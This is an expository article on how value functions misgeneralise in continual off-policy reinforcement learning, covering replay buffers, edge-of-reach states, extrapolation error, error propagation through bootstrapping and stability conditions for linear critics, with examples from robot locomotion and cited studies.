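# How value functions misgeneralise in continual off-policy reinforcement learning, and methods that reduce it

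## Learning values from stored experience while the world and the agent change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for each. Many agents learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given choice, and use it to decide what to do. They usually fit this function to stored experience, much of it collected when the agent behaved differently. As the agent, its task or its surroundings change, the agent needs value estimates for situations the stored experience barely covers. Those estimates can be badly wrong even when the function fits the stored data well, a failure called value misgeneralisation. "Value learning" here means learning to predict reward, not teaching a machine human values.

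### A robot learning to walk

In *A Walk in the Park*, for example, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) had an A1, a four-legged Unitree robot, learn to walk from scratch on real ground, without a simulator. Twenty times a second, the control program reads the state, $s$: the tilt of the body, its linear and angular velocity, the angles and speeds of the joints, which feet touch the ground, and the previous action. It then picks an action, $a$, a target position for each of the 12 joints. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, $\pi$. Each action earns a reward, $r$, of 1 if forward speed lies between a target speed and twice that speed. Outside that band, the reward falls towards 0. Turning also reduces the reward slightly.

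An early version of the reward measured forward speed relative to the robot's own body, and the robot learned to dive onto its head, because falling forwards quickly scores well by that measure. Smith and colleagues fixed this by measuring speed along the ground. This was a fault in the reward, whereas value misgeneralisation is an error in the estimate of future reward, which can occur even when the reward is exactly what the designers wanted.

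The discount factor, $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far ahead the agent should look. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview, illustrates this with a corridor of three squares and a reward of 1 for stepping out of the far end. With $\gamma = 0$, only the last step has any value. With $\gamma = 1$, an agent in the middle square has no reason to prefer either direction, since it can eventually reach the goal both ways. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a step towards the goal is worth 1 from the last square, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the first, so the agent can reach the goal by moving towards higher values.

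The value function for a policy $\pi$ has this definition:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\big|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,\big]$$

For the robot, this is the total discounted reward it can expect if it moves its joints to the targets $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over whatever chance there is in the world and in the policy. An infinite sum is awkward to measure, but it has a recursive form, the Bellman equation:

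$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}(s',a')\,\right], \qquad s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a),\quad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $p$ is the dynamics of the world, and $a'$ is the action the policy chooses in $s'$. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next.

One could estimate $Q^\pi$ without this equation by running the policy for many full episodes and averaging the totals. Murphy notes that these totals vary greatly between runs, and that the learner has to wait for each episode to finish. Temporal-difference learning needs only a single transition for each update. It moves the estimate on the left of the Bellman equation towards the right-hand side, which also contains an estimate. This is called bootstrapping. In Murphy's corridor, all values start at zero. The first episode to reach the goal sets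 the value of the last step to 1, the next sets the step before it to 0.9, and the third sets the first step to 0.81.

### The critic, the replay buffer and the actor

A table works for three squares. It cannot hold an entry for every posture of a robot, so a neural network, the critic, takes its place. The critic $Q_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, learns by minimising the temporal-difference loss:

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D},\; a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\left[\Big(Q_\phi(s,a) - \big(r + \gamma\, Q_{\bar\phi}(s',a')\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

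The set $\mathcal{D}$ is the replay buffer, the store of past transitions from which each training batch comes. The parts of the loss have different origins:

| Term | Meaning | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| $s, a$ | a past state and the action the agent took in it | replay buffer |
| $r, s'$ | the reward and next state that followed | replay buffer |
| $a'$ | the action the agent would choose in $s'$ today | current policy |
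| $Q_\phi(s,a)$ | the estimate under training | critic |
| $Q_{\bar\phi}(s',a')$ | the estimate inside the target | target network, a delayed copy of the critic |

The stored data include $s'$ but not $a'$, and the robot may never have tried $a'$ in $s'$. Suppose it reached $s'$ early on, while shuffling, and under its current policy it would take a long stride from there. The training target then depends on the critic's estimate for a stride the robot has never taken from that posture, and no recorded reward bears directly on that estimate.

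If the same weights produced both the estimate and the target in the loss, every update would shift both. A target network therefore computes the target with a second set of weights that trails the first, $\bar\phi \leftarrow (1-\tau)\bar\phi + \tau\phi$, with $\tau$ typically around 0.001. This makes the target change more slowly, but it adds no information about untried actions.

The critic rates actions, and something has to choose them. In an Atari game, with a handful of buttons, a program can rate every option and take the best. With 12 continuous joint targets it cannot, so a second network, the actor $\pi_\theta$, learns to propose actions the critic rates highly. Its weights $\theta$ change so as to increase

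$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\,Q_\phi(s,a)\,\right]$$

The states again come from the buffer and the actions from the current policy. The gradient passes back through the critic and shifts the joint targets in whichever direction raises the critic's value estimate, even if that estimate is wrong.

The method is therefore off-policy, meaning that it learns the value of one policy, the target policy, from data that other policies, the behaviour policies, collected. An on-policy method learns only about the policy that is gathering the data, and discards the data once that policy has changed. SARSA, an on-policy algorithm, sets $a'$ to the action the agent will take next, whereas Q-learning sets it to the action with the highest estimated value, whatever the agent does. Q-learning can therefore use transitions from old versions of the agent or from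 logs of an unrelated system.

Reusing stored experience matters most when new experience is slow to collect. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 100 training runs on three physical robots, states that keeping past data often improves sample efficiency by an order of magnitude. Randomly sampled old transitions are also less correlated than consecutive ones, which makes training the network more stable.

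A learner can get more from its stored data by updating more often. The update-to-data (UTD) ratio is the number of gradient updates per new environment step, and it is commonly set to 1. Smith and colleagues made 20 critic updates and one actor update between consecutive actions, and their robot walked after fewer than 20,000 steps, about 17 minutes of data. In their simulated comparison, a standard algorithm with a ratio of 20 needed roughly 30,000 steps to reach the target speed, and it improved further when they regularised or normalised the critic. However, As and colleagues warn that a high ratio can amplify approximation errors and overfitting.

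### Three sources of change

The buffer goes out of date as the robot learns, even if the floor doesn't change. The robot made random joint movements for the first minute, then shuffled, mostly backwards. After five minutes it was inching forward unsteadily, after ten it was taking large steps and losing its balance, and after fifteen it had settled on a more cautious gait. By then the critic was estimating the value of careful strides using a buffer full of lurches and falls. The correct values had also changed, because $Q^\pi$ depends on the policy. The same action in the same posture has a higher value once the robot has learned to continue from it.

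In this weak sense, ordinary off-policy training is already continual. *Continual Learning for Robotics* (2019), a survey, makes this connection explicit and treats the replay buffer as a form of rehearsal, which mixes old examples into new training so that a network keeps its earlier skills. The change is usually mild. It is often gradual, according to As and colleagues, because fresh data from the current policy keep entering the buffer.

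The other two sources are a sequence of tasks and drift in dynamics or rewards. A robot that has learned to walk may next have to climb, or its joints may wear while the task stays the same. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) classifies such cases by which parts of the problem change and what drives the change. Change is passive if it happens regardless of the agent's actions and active if it depends on them. It can also be smooth, with a limit on its speed, or piecewise, with stable periods between sudden changes, as in a sequence of tasks.

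The distinction matters in practice for a learner with a replay buffer. When only the policy has changed, old transitions are still accurate, since the same action in the same posture still leads to the same fall, but the buffer no longer represents what the current policy does. When the dynamics change, the stored $s'$ is no longer the state that would follow, and when the task changes, the stored $r$ is the wrong reward. As and colleagues faced a change in dynamics when they moved robots from a simulator to real ground, where the critic could be wrong even about familiar state-action pairs. They kept the simulator data to steady early training and phased it out as real data accumulated.

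Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define a problem more strictly as continual if "the best agents never stop learning". They fix a set of policies, for instance every possible setting of the weights in a given network, and treat an agent as a search through that set. An agent counts as having stopped learning if it can at some point settle on one policy for good. The problem is continual if every optimal agent keeps switching policies for ever.

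Abel and colleagues demonstrate their definition with ten small grid worlds that have different walls and rewards. At every step, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent is moved to another of the ten without being told. Over 250 runs, a Q-learning agent with a constant step size earned more on average than one whose step size shrank to zero. They call this result unsurprising and use it only to illustrate the definition. One difficulty is that the definition depends on the chosen set of policies, and a different choice can turn a continual problem into an ordinary one. They reply that in practice the architecture and the available computing power fix the set. That seems fair, though it means that whether a problem is continual depends partly on the size of the agent. Khetarpal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by starting from the environment. They note that one can redescribe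 a world with changing dynamics or rewards as a fixed world with a variable, such as time, that the agent does not observe.

The Bellman equation, as written above, assumes fixed dynamics and a fixed reward. When either drifts, $Q^\pi$ can change too, so the critic has to track a moving target instead of converging to a fixed one. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) concludes that the field needs new foundations. The obstacles it identifies include the Markov decision process (the formal model behind the equation), the focus on optimal policies, the use of the expected sum of rewards as the main measure of performance, and episodic benchmarks.

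### Should deployed agents keep learning?

Designers can avoid much of this trouble by switching learning off. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, and AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, both trained at length and then competed with frozen policies. *Position*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper by Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, calls this "train-then-fix" and argues against it for systems in "measurable deployment", where the agent lacks the capacity or resources to find an optimal policy but still receives a trustworthy reward signal after release. Under those conditions, the paper argues, the best agent keeps learning, so the problem is continual by Abel's definition.

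The world after deployment can differ from the one in training for four reasons. The agent's actions alter it, as when a recommendation system changes its users' tastes. Conditions also change independently of the agent, through seasons, ageing hardware or new regulations. The goals change when the people in charge revise their priorities. Finally, even in a world that never changed, the agent would meet new situations, because the world is too large for any finite training phase to cover.

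The best case study for value learning is Lyft, the ride-hailing company, which in 2021 began to update value estimates from live matches between drivers and riders. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. The system brought in over $30 million in additional annual revenue. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles over 400 million requests a day, collects new data and updates its model in cycles of about two hours. It now shows 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. But Cursor uses an on-policy method that needs fresh data, so its success is weak evidence about critics that learn from old data. Neither case study compares its system with an identical one retrained on a schedule, and that comparison is the most important evidence missing from the argument.

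Behdin and colleagues concede that periodic retraining is a legitimate way to keep learning, but they object that people outside the agent usually decide when it happens. They also exempt solved problems such as checkers, and settings where the reward is missing or unreliable. They are less convincing on safety. The safety objection is that engineers can test a frozen policy exhaustively before release. They answer that a frozen policy in a changing world also degrades, or has to wait for someone to step in. That is true, but a policy that follows a changing critic can also acquire new errors after testing, most likely in unfamiliar situations, where the critic has the least data.

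## What value misgeneralisation is and how it is measured

Every value estimate has a right answer: the discounted reward that the current policy would really collect after taking that action in that state. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, call the distance from that answer the value error:

$$\Delta(s,a) = Q_\phi(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Value misgeneralisation is a large value error on states or state-action pairs that the training data barely cover or omit, despite low error on data similar to the training data. Researchers call these poorly covered cases out-of-distribution (OOD). The definition requires low error on familiar data because a critic that is wrong everywhere has the more basic problem of not having learned. *MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing et al., 2024) uses "misgeneralization" in this sense to stress the shift between the policies that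 collected the data and the policy whose value the critic is learning.

Coverage is a matter of degree. A robot's joint angles are continuous, so almost no exact state-action pair occurs twice. A pair counts as covered if the buffer holds enough similar pairs, and any cut-off for "enough" or "similar" is partly arbitrary.

### Unseen actions, unseen states and outdated values

Let $\rho_{\mathcal D}(s,a)$ be the density with which a pair occurs in the buffer. It has two factors:

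$$\rho_{\mathcal D}(s,a) = \rho_{\mathcal D}(s)\,\rho_{\mathcal D}(a \mid s)$$

A state-action pair can therefore be OOD because the data lacks the state, or because the data includes the state but not that action in it. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to the training target, $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$. The target is reliable only if the data covers both the state $s'$ and the action $a'$ in that state. Transitions that end the episode are an exception, because their target is just $r$.

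A critic can also be wrong about a pair that the buffer does contain, if the true value of that pair has changed since the agent recorded it. The walking robot could face all three situations:

| Query | What the buffer holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen action in a recorded state | the state, with other actions | a long stride from a posture in which the robot has only ever shuffled |
| Unseen state | nothing similar | the first steps on a steep slope |
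| Recorded pair whose true value has changed | the pair itself | a familiar push-off after a joint has worn |

Only errors on unseen actions and unseen states are failures of generalisation. With the worn joint, the critic may fit its data correctly and still be wrong because the data are out of date. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, separating poor data coverage and ordinary policy updates from real changes in rewards or dynamics. It also describes identifying which part of the environment has changed from interaction data alone as an open problem. An agent whose estimates suddenly become inaccurate may therefore be unable to tell whether it has met unfamiliar states or actions or whether the environment has changed.

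Outdated values are easier to correct when only the policy has changed, because the stored transitions are still accurate. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* that the current policy affects a one-step target only through the action $a'$. Recomputing the target with the current policy's $a'$ brings the old pair up to date. But the agent may never have tried that action in $s'$, so the correction can depend on an unseen action.

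Some algorithms use multi-step targets, which add up several recorded rewards before bootstrapping. These rewards come from the old policy's actions, so the targets carry a bias that depends on the age of the data. This bias may matter less than expected. Kleuker and colleagues did not correct for it in a study of roughly 27,000 training runs on fourteen tasks, and training on replayed multi-step segments still improved performance, most clearly in continuous control. After the reward or dynamics change, however, the agent needs new data.

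### How queries leave the data

In ordinary replay, unseen actions are the main risk to the training target. An agent that arrives in $s'$ usually acts there next, so $s'$ is soon stored again as the starting state of the next transition. Sims and colleagues note that, for this reason, a dataset of complete trajectories covers the states used in training targets, but often not the actions.

The problem remains even when the buffer covers both the old policy and the new one well. Suppose both start from the same state and the buffer holds many complete runs of each, but the old policy led the robot into a crouch that the new policy never enters. Updating the old transition into the crouch requires the critic's value for the new policy's action in the crouch, and neither set of runs contains that action in that state. Voelcker and colleagues use a similar example to explain why no observed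 transition supports the estimate.

The robot may also reach unseen states because a changed policy takes it to speeds and angles it has never experienced, or because a new task puts it on stairs. If it acts there, it records what happens, and the new data can correct the critic. This corrective feedback is an online agent's main protection against value errors. When the critic overestimates the value of a behaviour, the agent tends to try it, and the worse-than-predicted result is added to the buffer.

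A replay buffer has a maximum capacity, and once it is full, new transitions replace the oldest ones, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes. The buffer then loses states the robot visited only long ago. This seldom harms the training target directly, because the step that followed a surviving transition is newer and so is still in the buffer. It causes problems when the robot returns to a situation whose transitions have been discarded.

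The remaining source of misgeneralisation is simulated experience. Some agents train partly on short imagined trajectories, called rollouts. Ending these early can leave some states whose values the critic constantly uses but is never trained to predict.

### States at the edge of reach

Sims and colleagues found this problem in offline model-based learning, in which an agent cannot collect data beyond a fixed dataset. The agent fits a dynamics model to the dataset, then uses the model to generate rollouts that start from recorded states and follow the current policy. The rollouts cover the current policy's actions well because that policy chooses every action. But model errors accumulate along a rollout, so designers keep rollouts short, at one or five steps in these experiments.

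Suppose rollouts have length $k$ and a state D is exactly $k$ steps from the nearest recorded state. A rollout can then reach D only on its last step, so D appears in the data as a next state $s'$ but never as a starting state $s$. Its value therefore enters the training targets, but no update ever corrects it. A state is edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at step $k$ of a rollout and no policy can reach it earlier. Sims and colleagues call the use of these uncorrected values in training targets "bootstrapping from the void". Longer training does not correct them, and neither do more rollouts of the same length.

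Researchers usually attributed failures in this kind of learning to error in the dynamics model. Sims and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the learned model with the true simulator, which has no error. On a standard benchmark where a score of 100 marks expert performance, the leading method's score fell from 115.2 to 7.7 on one dataset for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and from 112.6 to 6.1 on one for the one-legged Hopper. Across the nine datasets, scores fell by more than 80% on five and barely moved on two.

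Swapping in a perfect model removed the model error, but it also removed the penalty that the leading method subtracts wherever its model is uncertain, because a perfect model has no uncertainty. That fits Sims and colleagues' explanation that the penalty had been accidentally keeping agents away from edge-of-reach states, since both those states and model uncertainty tend to lie far from the data. Their check on the size of the values is also persuasive. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a constant reward of $r$ per step is worth $r/(1-\gamma) = 100r$. The critic's estimates passed $10^{10}$, which would require rewards of about $10^8$ per step, but the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10.

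The best causal evidence comes from a toy world, a flat plane on which each action moves the agent by a chosen amount. Rollouts lasted 10 steps and full episodes lasted 30. The agent improved for the first 25 passes of training, then began to aim at places where the critic's values were wrong. After about 160 passes, it was reaching edge-of-reach states and its performance collapsed. In a second run, Sims and colleagues inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states and changed nothing else. The agent learned the task, although the correction applied to only 0.4% of the states in training.

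An online agent can walk to D in the real world and find out what happens there, so the experiments apply most directly to agents that cannot do this or that rely heavily on short rollouts between real steps.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations

A state can also be new because it combines familiar elements in a new way. Duan, He and colleagues (2025), in *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, trained driving agents in a simulated roundabout with four other vehicles, either all cars or all bicycles, then tested them in mixed traffic. The cars were about six times as fast as the bicycles, so mixed traffic required different driving from either kind alone.

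Neither exploration nor longer rollouts during training can solve this, because the simulator never generates mixed traffic, no matter how the agent drives.

Duan and colleagues examined a critic trained with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of actions the data do not support. The critic gave similar values to familiar and unfamiliar combinations, which they interpret as a sign of memorisation. Similar values are wrong only where the true returns differ, so the critic's values need to be compared with the reward the agent went on to collect. Duan and colleagues plot this comparison for successful and failed episodes and conclude that the critic's predictions are unreliable.

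The crash counts don't isolate the critic's errors, because a policy can generalise badly to new combinations without a critic. PPO, a standard algorithm that trains an actor with the help of a critic, averaged 36.0 crashes in mixed traffic. A network that copied successful driving and had no value function averaged 37.7, while a different copying method, based on a diffusion model, averaged 20.0. The test in the strategy game StarCraft has a similar limitation. Agents trained in teams of a single unit type and then played in mixed teams, where performance dropped by 33.3% with three units a side and by 55.2% with five. Those agents choose actions with the actor alone, so the drop shows that new combinations are hard but doesn't measure how wrong the values were.

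### How it differs from neighbouring failures

Several other failures also produce wrong values. They often occur together with misgeneralisation, but they can also occur separately from it, and the remedies differ.

Overfitting is a gap between performance on the training data and on fresh data from the same source. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) measured it as error on held-out transitions. The paper compared overfitting with other explanations for poor learning from limited data, including the shift in actions, and concluded that it was the main bottleneck. Misgeneralisation can also occur without overfitting, as in the edge-of-reach problem. However many fresh rollouts the simulator supplied, the values at the edge would still be arbitrary. A test on held-out rollouts would not reveal this, because those rollouts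 would look just like the ones in training.

Overestimation concerns the direction of the error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two easily confused causes, which are taking a maximum over noisy estimates and choosing an action outside the dataset. Suppose a game has ten buttons, each worth exactly 5, and the agent has pressed each one thousands of times. If its estimates scatter between 4 and 6, the highest is close to 6, and a target that uses the maximum will be too high. The data cover every button well, so this is overestimation without misgeneralisation. A critic may also misgeneralise without overestimating, for example if it assigns too low a value to an excellent but untried stride. That error can last a long time, because the agent has no reason to try the stride.

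Forgetting happens when later training makes a once-accurate estimate worse. The critic's error at the edge-of-reach state D is misgeneralisation without forgetting, because its estimate there was never accurate. The two failures overlap when a buffer has dropped its old data. For example, if a robot's critic once estimated the value of stairs accurately, and those estimates drift after the stair data has gone, the critic has both forgotten and misgeneralised.

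Plasticity loss is a decline in a network's ability to fit new targets after long training. A new network can misgeneralise before this decline begins. Voelcker and colleagues found the worst overestimation near the start of training, when the data covered few states and actions and the networks had been trained only briefly.

### Measuring the gap on a simulated dog

The clearest measurement of how a value function responds to unseen actions comes from the same group, Voelcker and colleagues, in a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. They trained a simulated dog to walk using TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that keeps two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. The dog is one of the two hardest bodies in the DeepMind Control suite, a standard set of simulated control tasks. They also regularised the network to keep its values from diverging,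 so the critic already had the common protections against overestimation.

As the dog trained, they set aside each new transition with a probability of 5%, and the critic never learned from those. At regular intervals they computed the critic's loss on three sets of transitions:

- **Training data:** transitions from the replay buffer.
- **Held-out data:** the transitions they had set aside, which came from the same past policies.
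- **Current-policy actions:** new transitions from the held-out states. They reset the simulator to each of these states, let the current policy choose an action, and simulated what followed.

The held-out data and the current-policy actions share their starting states, so comparing them isolates the effect of the action. With one update per environment step, the loss was lowest on the training data, higher on the held-out data and highest on the current-policy actions. The first rise, from training data to held-out data, is overfitting. A conventional validation set would miss the second rise, on current-policy actions, and the critic's targets depend on those actions. Adding a small share of model-generated transitions for current-policy actions closed the gap between the held-out data and those actions.

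Voelcker and colleagues also compared the critic's values with the returns the dog achieved at update-to-data (UTD) ratios of 1, 8 and 16. Overestimation grew as the ratio rose. The continued arrival of new experience kept the values from diverging permanently, but the effects of severe early overestimation took a long time to fade. They infer that higher ratios make generalisation to unseen actions harder. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they show the ordering of the three losses only at a ratio of 1.

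Voelcker and colleagues ran the three-way comparison on one task, though they also found the overestimation on their other dog and humanoid tasks. The comparison tests only unseen actions, because every starting state comes from past behaviour. They acknowledge that the states in a replay buffer also differ from those the current policy visits, and that this might matter more in other environments.

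A more serious limit is that the loss compares the critic's estimate with a reward plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state, and these can agree while both are wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues show this with a two-state example in which every reward is zero, so every true value is zero too. The buffer holds only the transition from $s_0$ to $s_1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a critic that assigns 10 to $s_1$ and 9 to $s_0$ satisfies the Bellman equation exactly on this buffer, and so does one that assigns 10 million and 9 million.

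They also derive how the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation, the Bellman error $\epsilon$, depends on the value errors:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right]$$

If every value estimate is 100 too high and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bootstrapped targets are 99 too high, so the Bellman error is only $100 - 99 = 1$. Estimates that are correct on average but randomly 1 too high or too low produce a Bellman error of about the same size. Value errors that differ a hundredfold can therefore produce similar Bellman errors.

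In practice, too, a method with a lower Bellman error can produce less accurate values. Fujimoto and colleagues evaluated a fixed policy for a simulated humanoid using data from a much noisier policy. One method minimised the Bellman error directly and reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its values were off by 63% of the average true value. Another method, which trained towards a slowly updated target as most modern critics do, had a mean squared Bellman error of 484, but its values were off by only 10%.

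This objection weakens the dog-walk result but does not overturn it. By the equation above, a mismatch on current-policy actions means that at least one of the two estimates is wrong, so the high loss is a sign of real error. The ordering of the losses is weaker evidence, because a set with a lower loss could have a larger bias shared by both estimates. The ordering has some support from Fujimoto and colleagues, who found that Bellman error and value error were strongly correlated among critics trained by the same algorithm, though only when both were measured on data from the policy under evaluation. The growth in overestimation is closer to a measurement of value error, because it is based on comparing the critic's estimates with the rewards the dog earned.

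A direct test would run the current policy from each state and action until further rewards add little to the discounted total, then compare that total with the critic's estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues estimated true values from simulated runs of this kind. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each run needs several hundred steps, and the test requires restoring any state exactly. This is possible in a simulator but not with a real robot, which cannot be returned to an exact state in mid-motion.

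## How one wrong estimate spreads to others

When a critic misjudges an untried action, bootstrapping usually copies the error into the training targets of other state-action pairs, including pairs for which the buffer holds accurate data. A game with two states shows how this happens.

### A wrong value with no training error

In state A the agent has one action, which leads to state B and gives no reward. In B it can stop, for a reward of 1, or jump, for a reward of 0. Either action ends the episode. The buffer holds the move from A to B and a stop at B, but no jump. The critic's estimate for jumping is therefore not based on any recorded jump, and it is 5.

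The agent chooses the action with the highest estimate, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the target for A is $0 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$.

| Pair | In the buffer | Estimate | Training target | Best achievable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, move | yes | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| B, stop | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, jump | no | 5 | none | 0 |

The loss on all recorded data is zero, yet the estimated value of A is five times too high. The agent won't even get the 0.9 available from A, because it will jump at B.

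A lookup table would make the same mistake if its entry for jumping started at 5. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves a general version of this for tables. Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the correct values for a different environment, in which every untried action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial estimate. In this game, jumping would give a reward of 5 in that environment. The paper calls unrealistic values for unseen state-action pairs "extrapolation error".

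The later paper on the Bellman error by Fujimoto and colleagues includes a theorem that locates the source of the mistake. The value error at a pair is the discounted sum of the Bellman errors along the path the current policy would follow from there:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\epsilon(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

The Bellman error is 0 at A and 5 at the jump, so the value error at A is $0 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, relative to the return of 0 that this agent would actually collect. The training loss includes the Bellman error at A but not the one at the jump.

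Discounting shrinks the error as it spreads back to earlier states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 5 adds about 1.7 to the value estimate of a state ten steps earlier. With the more common $\gamma = 0.99$, it adds about 4.5 at ten steps and 1.8 at a hundred.

Small errors can also add up along a path, even when the data cover the whole task. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) derives how fast they add up without discounting. If the errors at different steps are random and only weakly correlated, the typical value error at the start of a task with $H$ steps is about $\sqrt{H \times L}$, where $L$ is the average squared one-step error. For example, if a task has 100 steps and $L$ is 0.01, the typical one-step error is 0.1 and the typical value error at the start is about 1. If all the one-step errors had the same sign, the value error at the start would be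 about 10. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) observed large value errors in one-step deep Q-learning on a long task, and no choice of hyperparameters fixed the problem. Missing data cannot explain this result, because the datasets covered the task uniformly.

Multi-step targets depend on fewer estimates, but they also reflect any poor actions in the recorded data. Xu and colleagues therefore extend a target through a recorded action only if the critic's estimate for that action is at least as high as its estimate for the best of several alternatives sampled from a model of the behaviour policy. On a test problem with known values, this gave smaller value errors than either one-step targets or fixed-length multi-step targets.

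### Repairing the error by acting on it

If the agent in the two-state game is free to play, acting on its wrong estimate produces the data that corrects it. The agent moves to B, jumps because it estimates the jump's value at 5, and receives nothing. The buffer now contains the jump, and training lowers the jump's estimated value to 0. Stopping becomes the best action at B, so the target for A falls to $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. If an update at A happens before the jump's estimated value has fallen, the target is still 4.5.

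*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) introduces corrective feedback with a bandit problem, where each action gives its full reward at once and no later state matters. An agent that picks the most overrated action immediately learns that action's true value, which corrects the error. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup note that overestimation can be useful in this setting because it encourages exploration.

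The repair works well only for overestimates. If jumping gave a reward of 3 but the critic's estimate was 0, the agent would stop every time. Only exploration that ignores the estimates, such as an occasional random action, would reveal the error.

### When the error feeds itself

So far the estimate for jumping has stayed at 5 while the value of A changed. In a neural network the two estimates share weights, so an update to one usually moves the other. Suppose the sharing keeps the estimate for jumping at 1.2 times the value of A. Each round of training then replaces the value of A with

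$$0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$$

times its old value. After 50 rounds the error has grown about 47-fold, from 4.5 to more than 200, in a game whose largest reward is 1. With a ratio of 1.1 the factor would be 0.99, and the error would slowly shrink until stopping looked better than jumping. The threshold is $1/\gamma$, or about 1.11.

*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) describes the same "vicious loop" in networks that learn from fixed datasets. An overestimated value raises the values of neighbouring actions, and because the network's output is smooth, those increases can raise the overestimated value further.

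For a real network, one can estimate the strength of the link from gradients. Let $f$ be the network's output and $x$ and $x'$ two state-action pairs. The neural tangent kernel is

$$k(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

A small training step that raises the output at $x$ by one unit changes the output at $x'$ by about $k(x,x')/k(x,x)$ units. In the game, this ratio is 1.2. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) uses the kernel $k$ to study diverging values in offline learning. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) measured how strongly the kernel links different state-action pairs in freshly initialised networks.

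### The stability condition

For a linear critic, which multiplies fixed features by learned weights, one can work out in advance whether errors will grow. Let $Q(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, where $\phi$ is the list of features and $\theta$ the weights. The average temporal-difference update, with step size $\alpha$, is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(b - M\theta), \qquad M = \Phi^\top K\,\Phi, \qquad K = D\,(I - \gamma P\Pi)$$

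Each row of $\Phi$ holds the features of one state-action pair, and $b$ collects the rewards. The diagonal matrix $D$ contains how often each pair occurs in the training data. $P$ contains the transition probabilities and $\Pi$ the target policy's action probabilities, so $P\Pi$ gives the probability of going from one pair to the next. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) calls $K$ the key matrix.

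If $\theta^*$ solves $M\theta^* = b$, every update multiplies the error $\theta - \theta^*$ by $I - \alpha M$. With a single weight, $M is a number$. The error shrinks if $M$ is positive and the step size is small enough, and it grows if $M$ is negative. In the two-state game with shared weights, $M$ is $1 - 0.9 \times 1.2 = -0.08$ up to a positive factor, and a full step multiplies the error by 1.08, as before. With many weights, stability requires every eigenvalue of $M$ to have a positive real part.

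If no feature is redundant, this holds whenever $K$ is positive definite, meaning that $y^\top K y > 0$ for every non-zero vector $y$. Sutton and colleagues show that $K$ is always positive definite when the data come from the target policy. They explain this informally by treating a value estimate as a promise of future reward. An agent that enters an overvalued state must also leave it, and then either a high reward arrives or the estimate falls. With off-policy data, the behaviour policy may depart from the target policy at that point, and then "the promise is excused and need never be fulfilled", as with the untested jump at B.

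A replay buffer mixes data from several old policies, $\Pi_1$ to $\Pi_n$. By adding and subtracting $\gamma P\Pi_i$ for each of them, Voelcker and colleagues split the key matrix into two parts:

$$K = \underbrace{\sum_{i} D_i\,(I - \gamma P\Pi_i)}_{\text{on-policy part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\gamma\sum_{i} D_i P\,(\Pi_i - \Pi)}_{\text{policy difference}}$$

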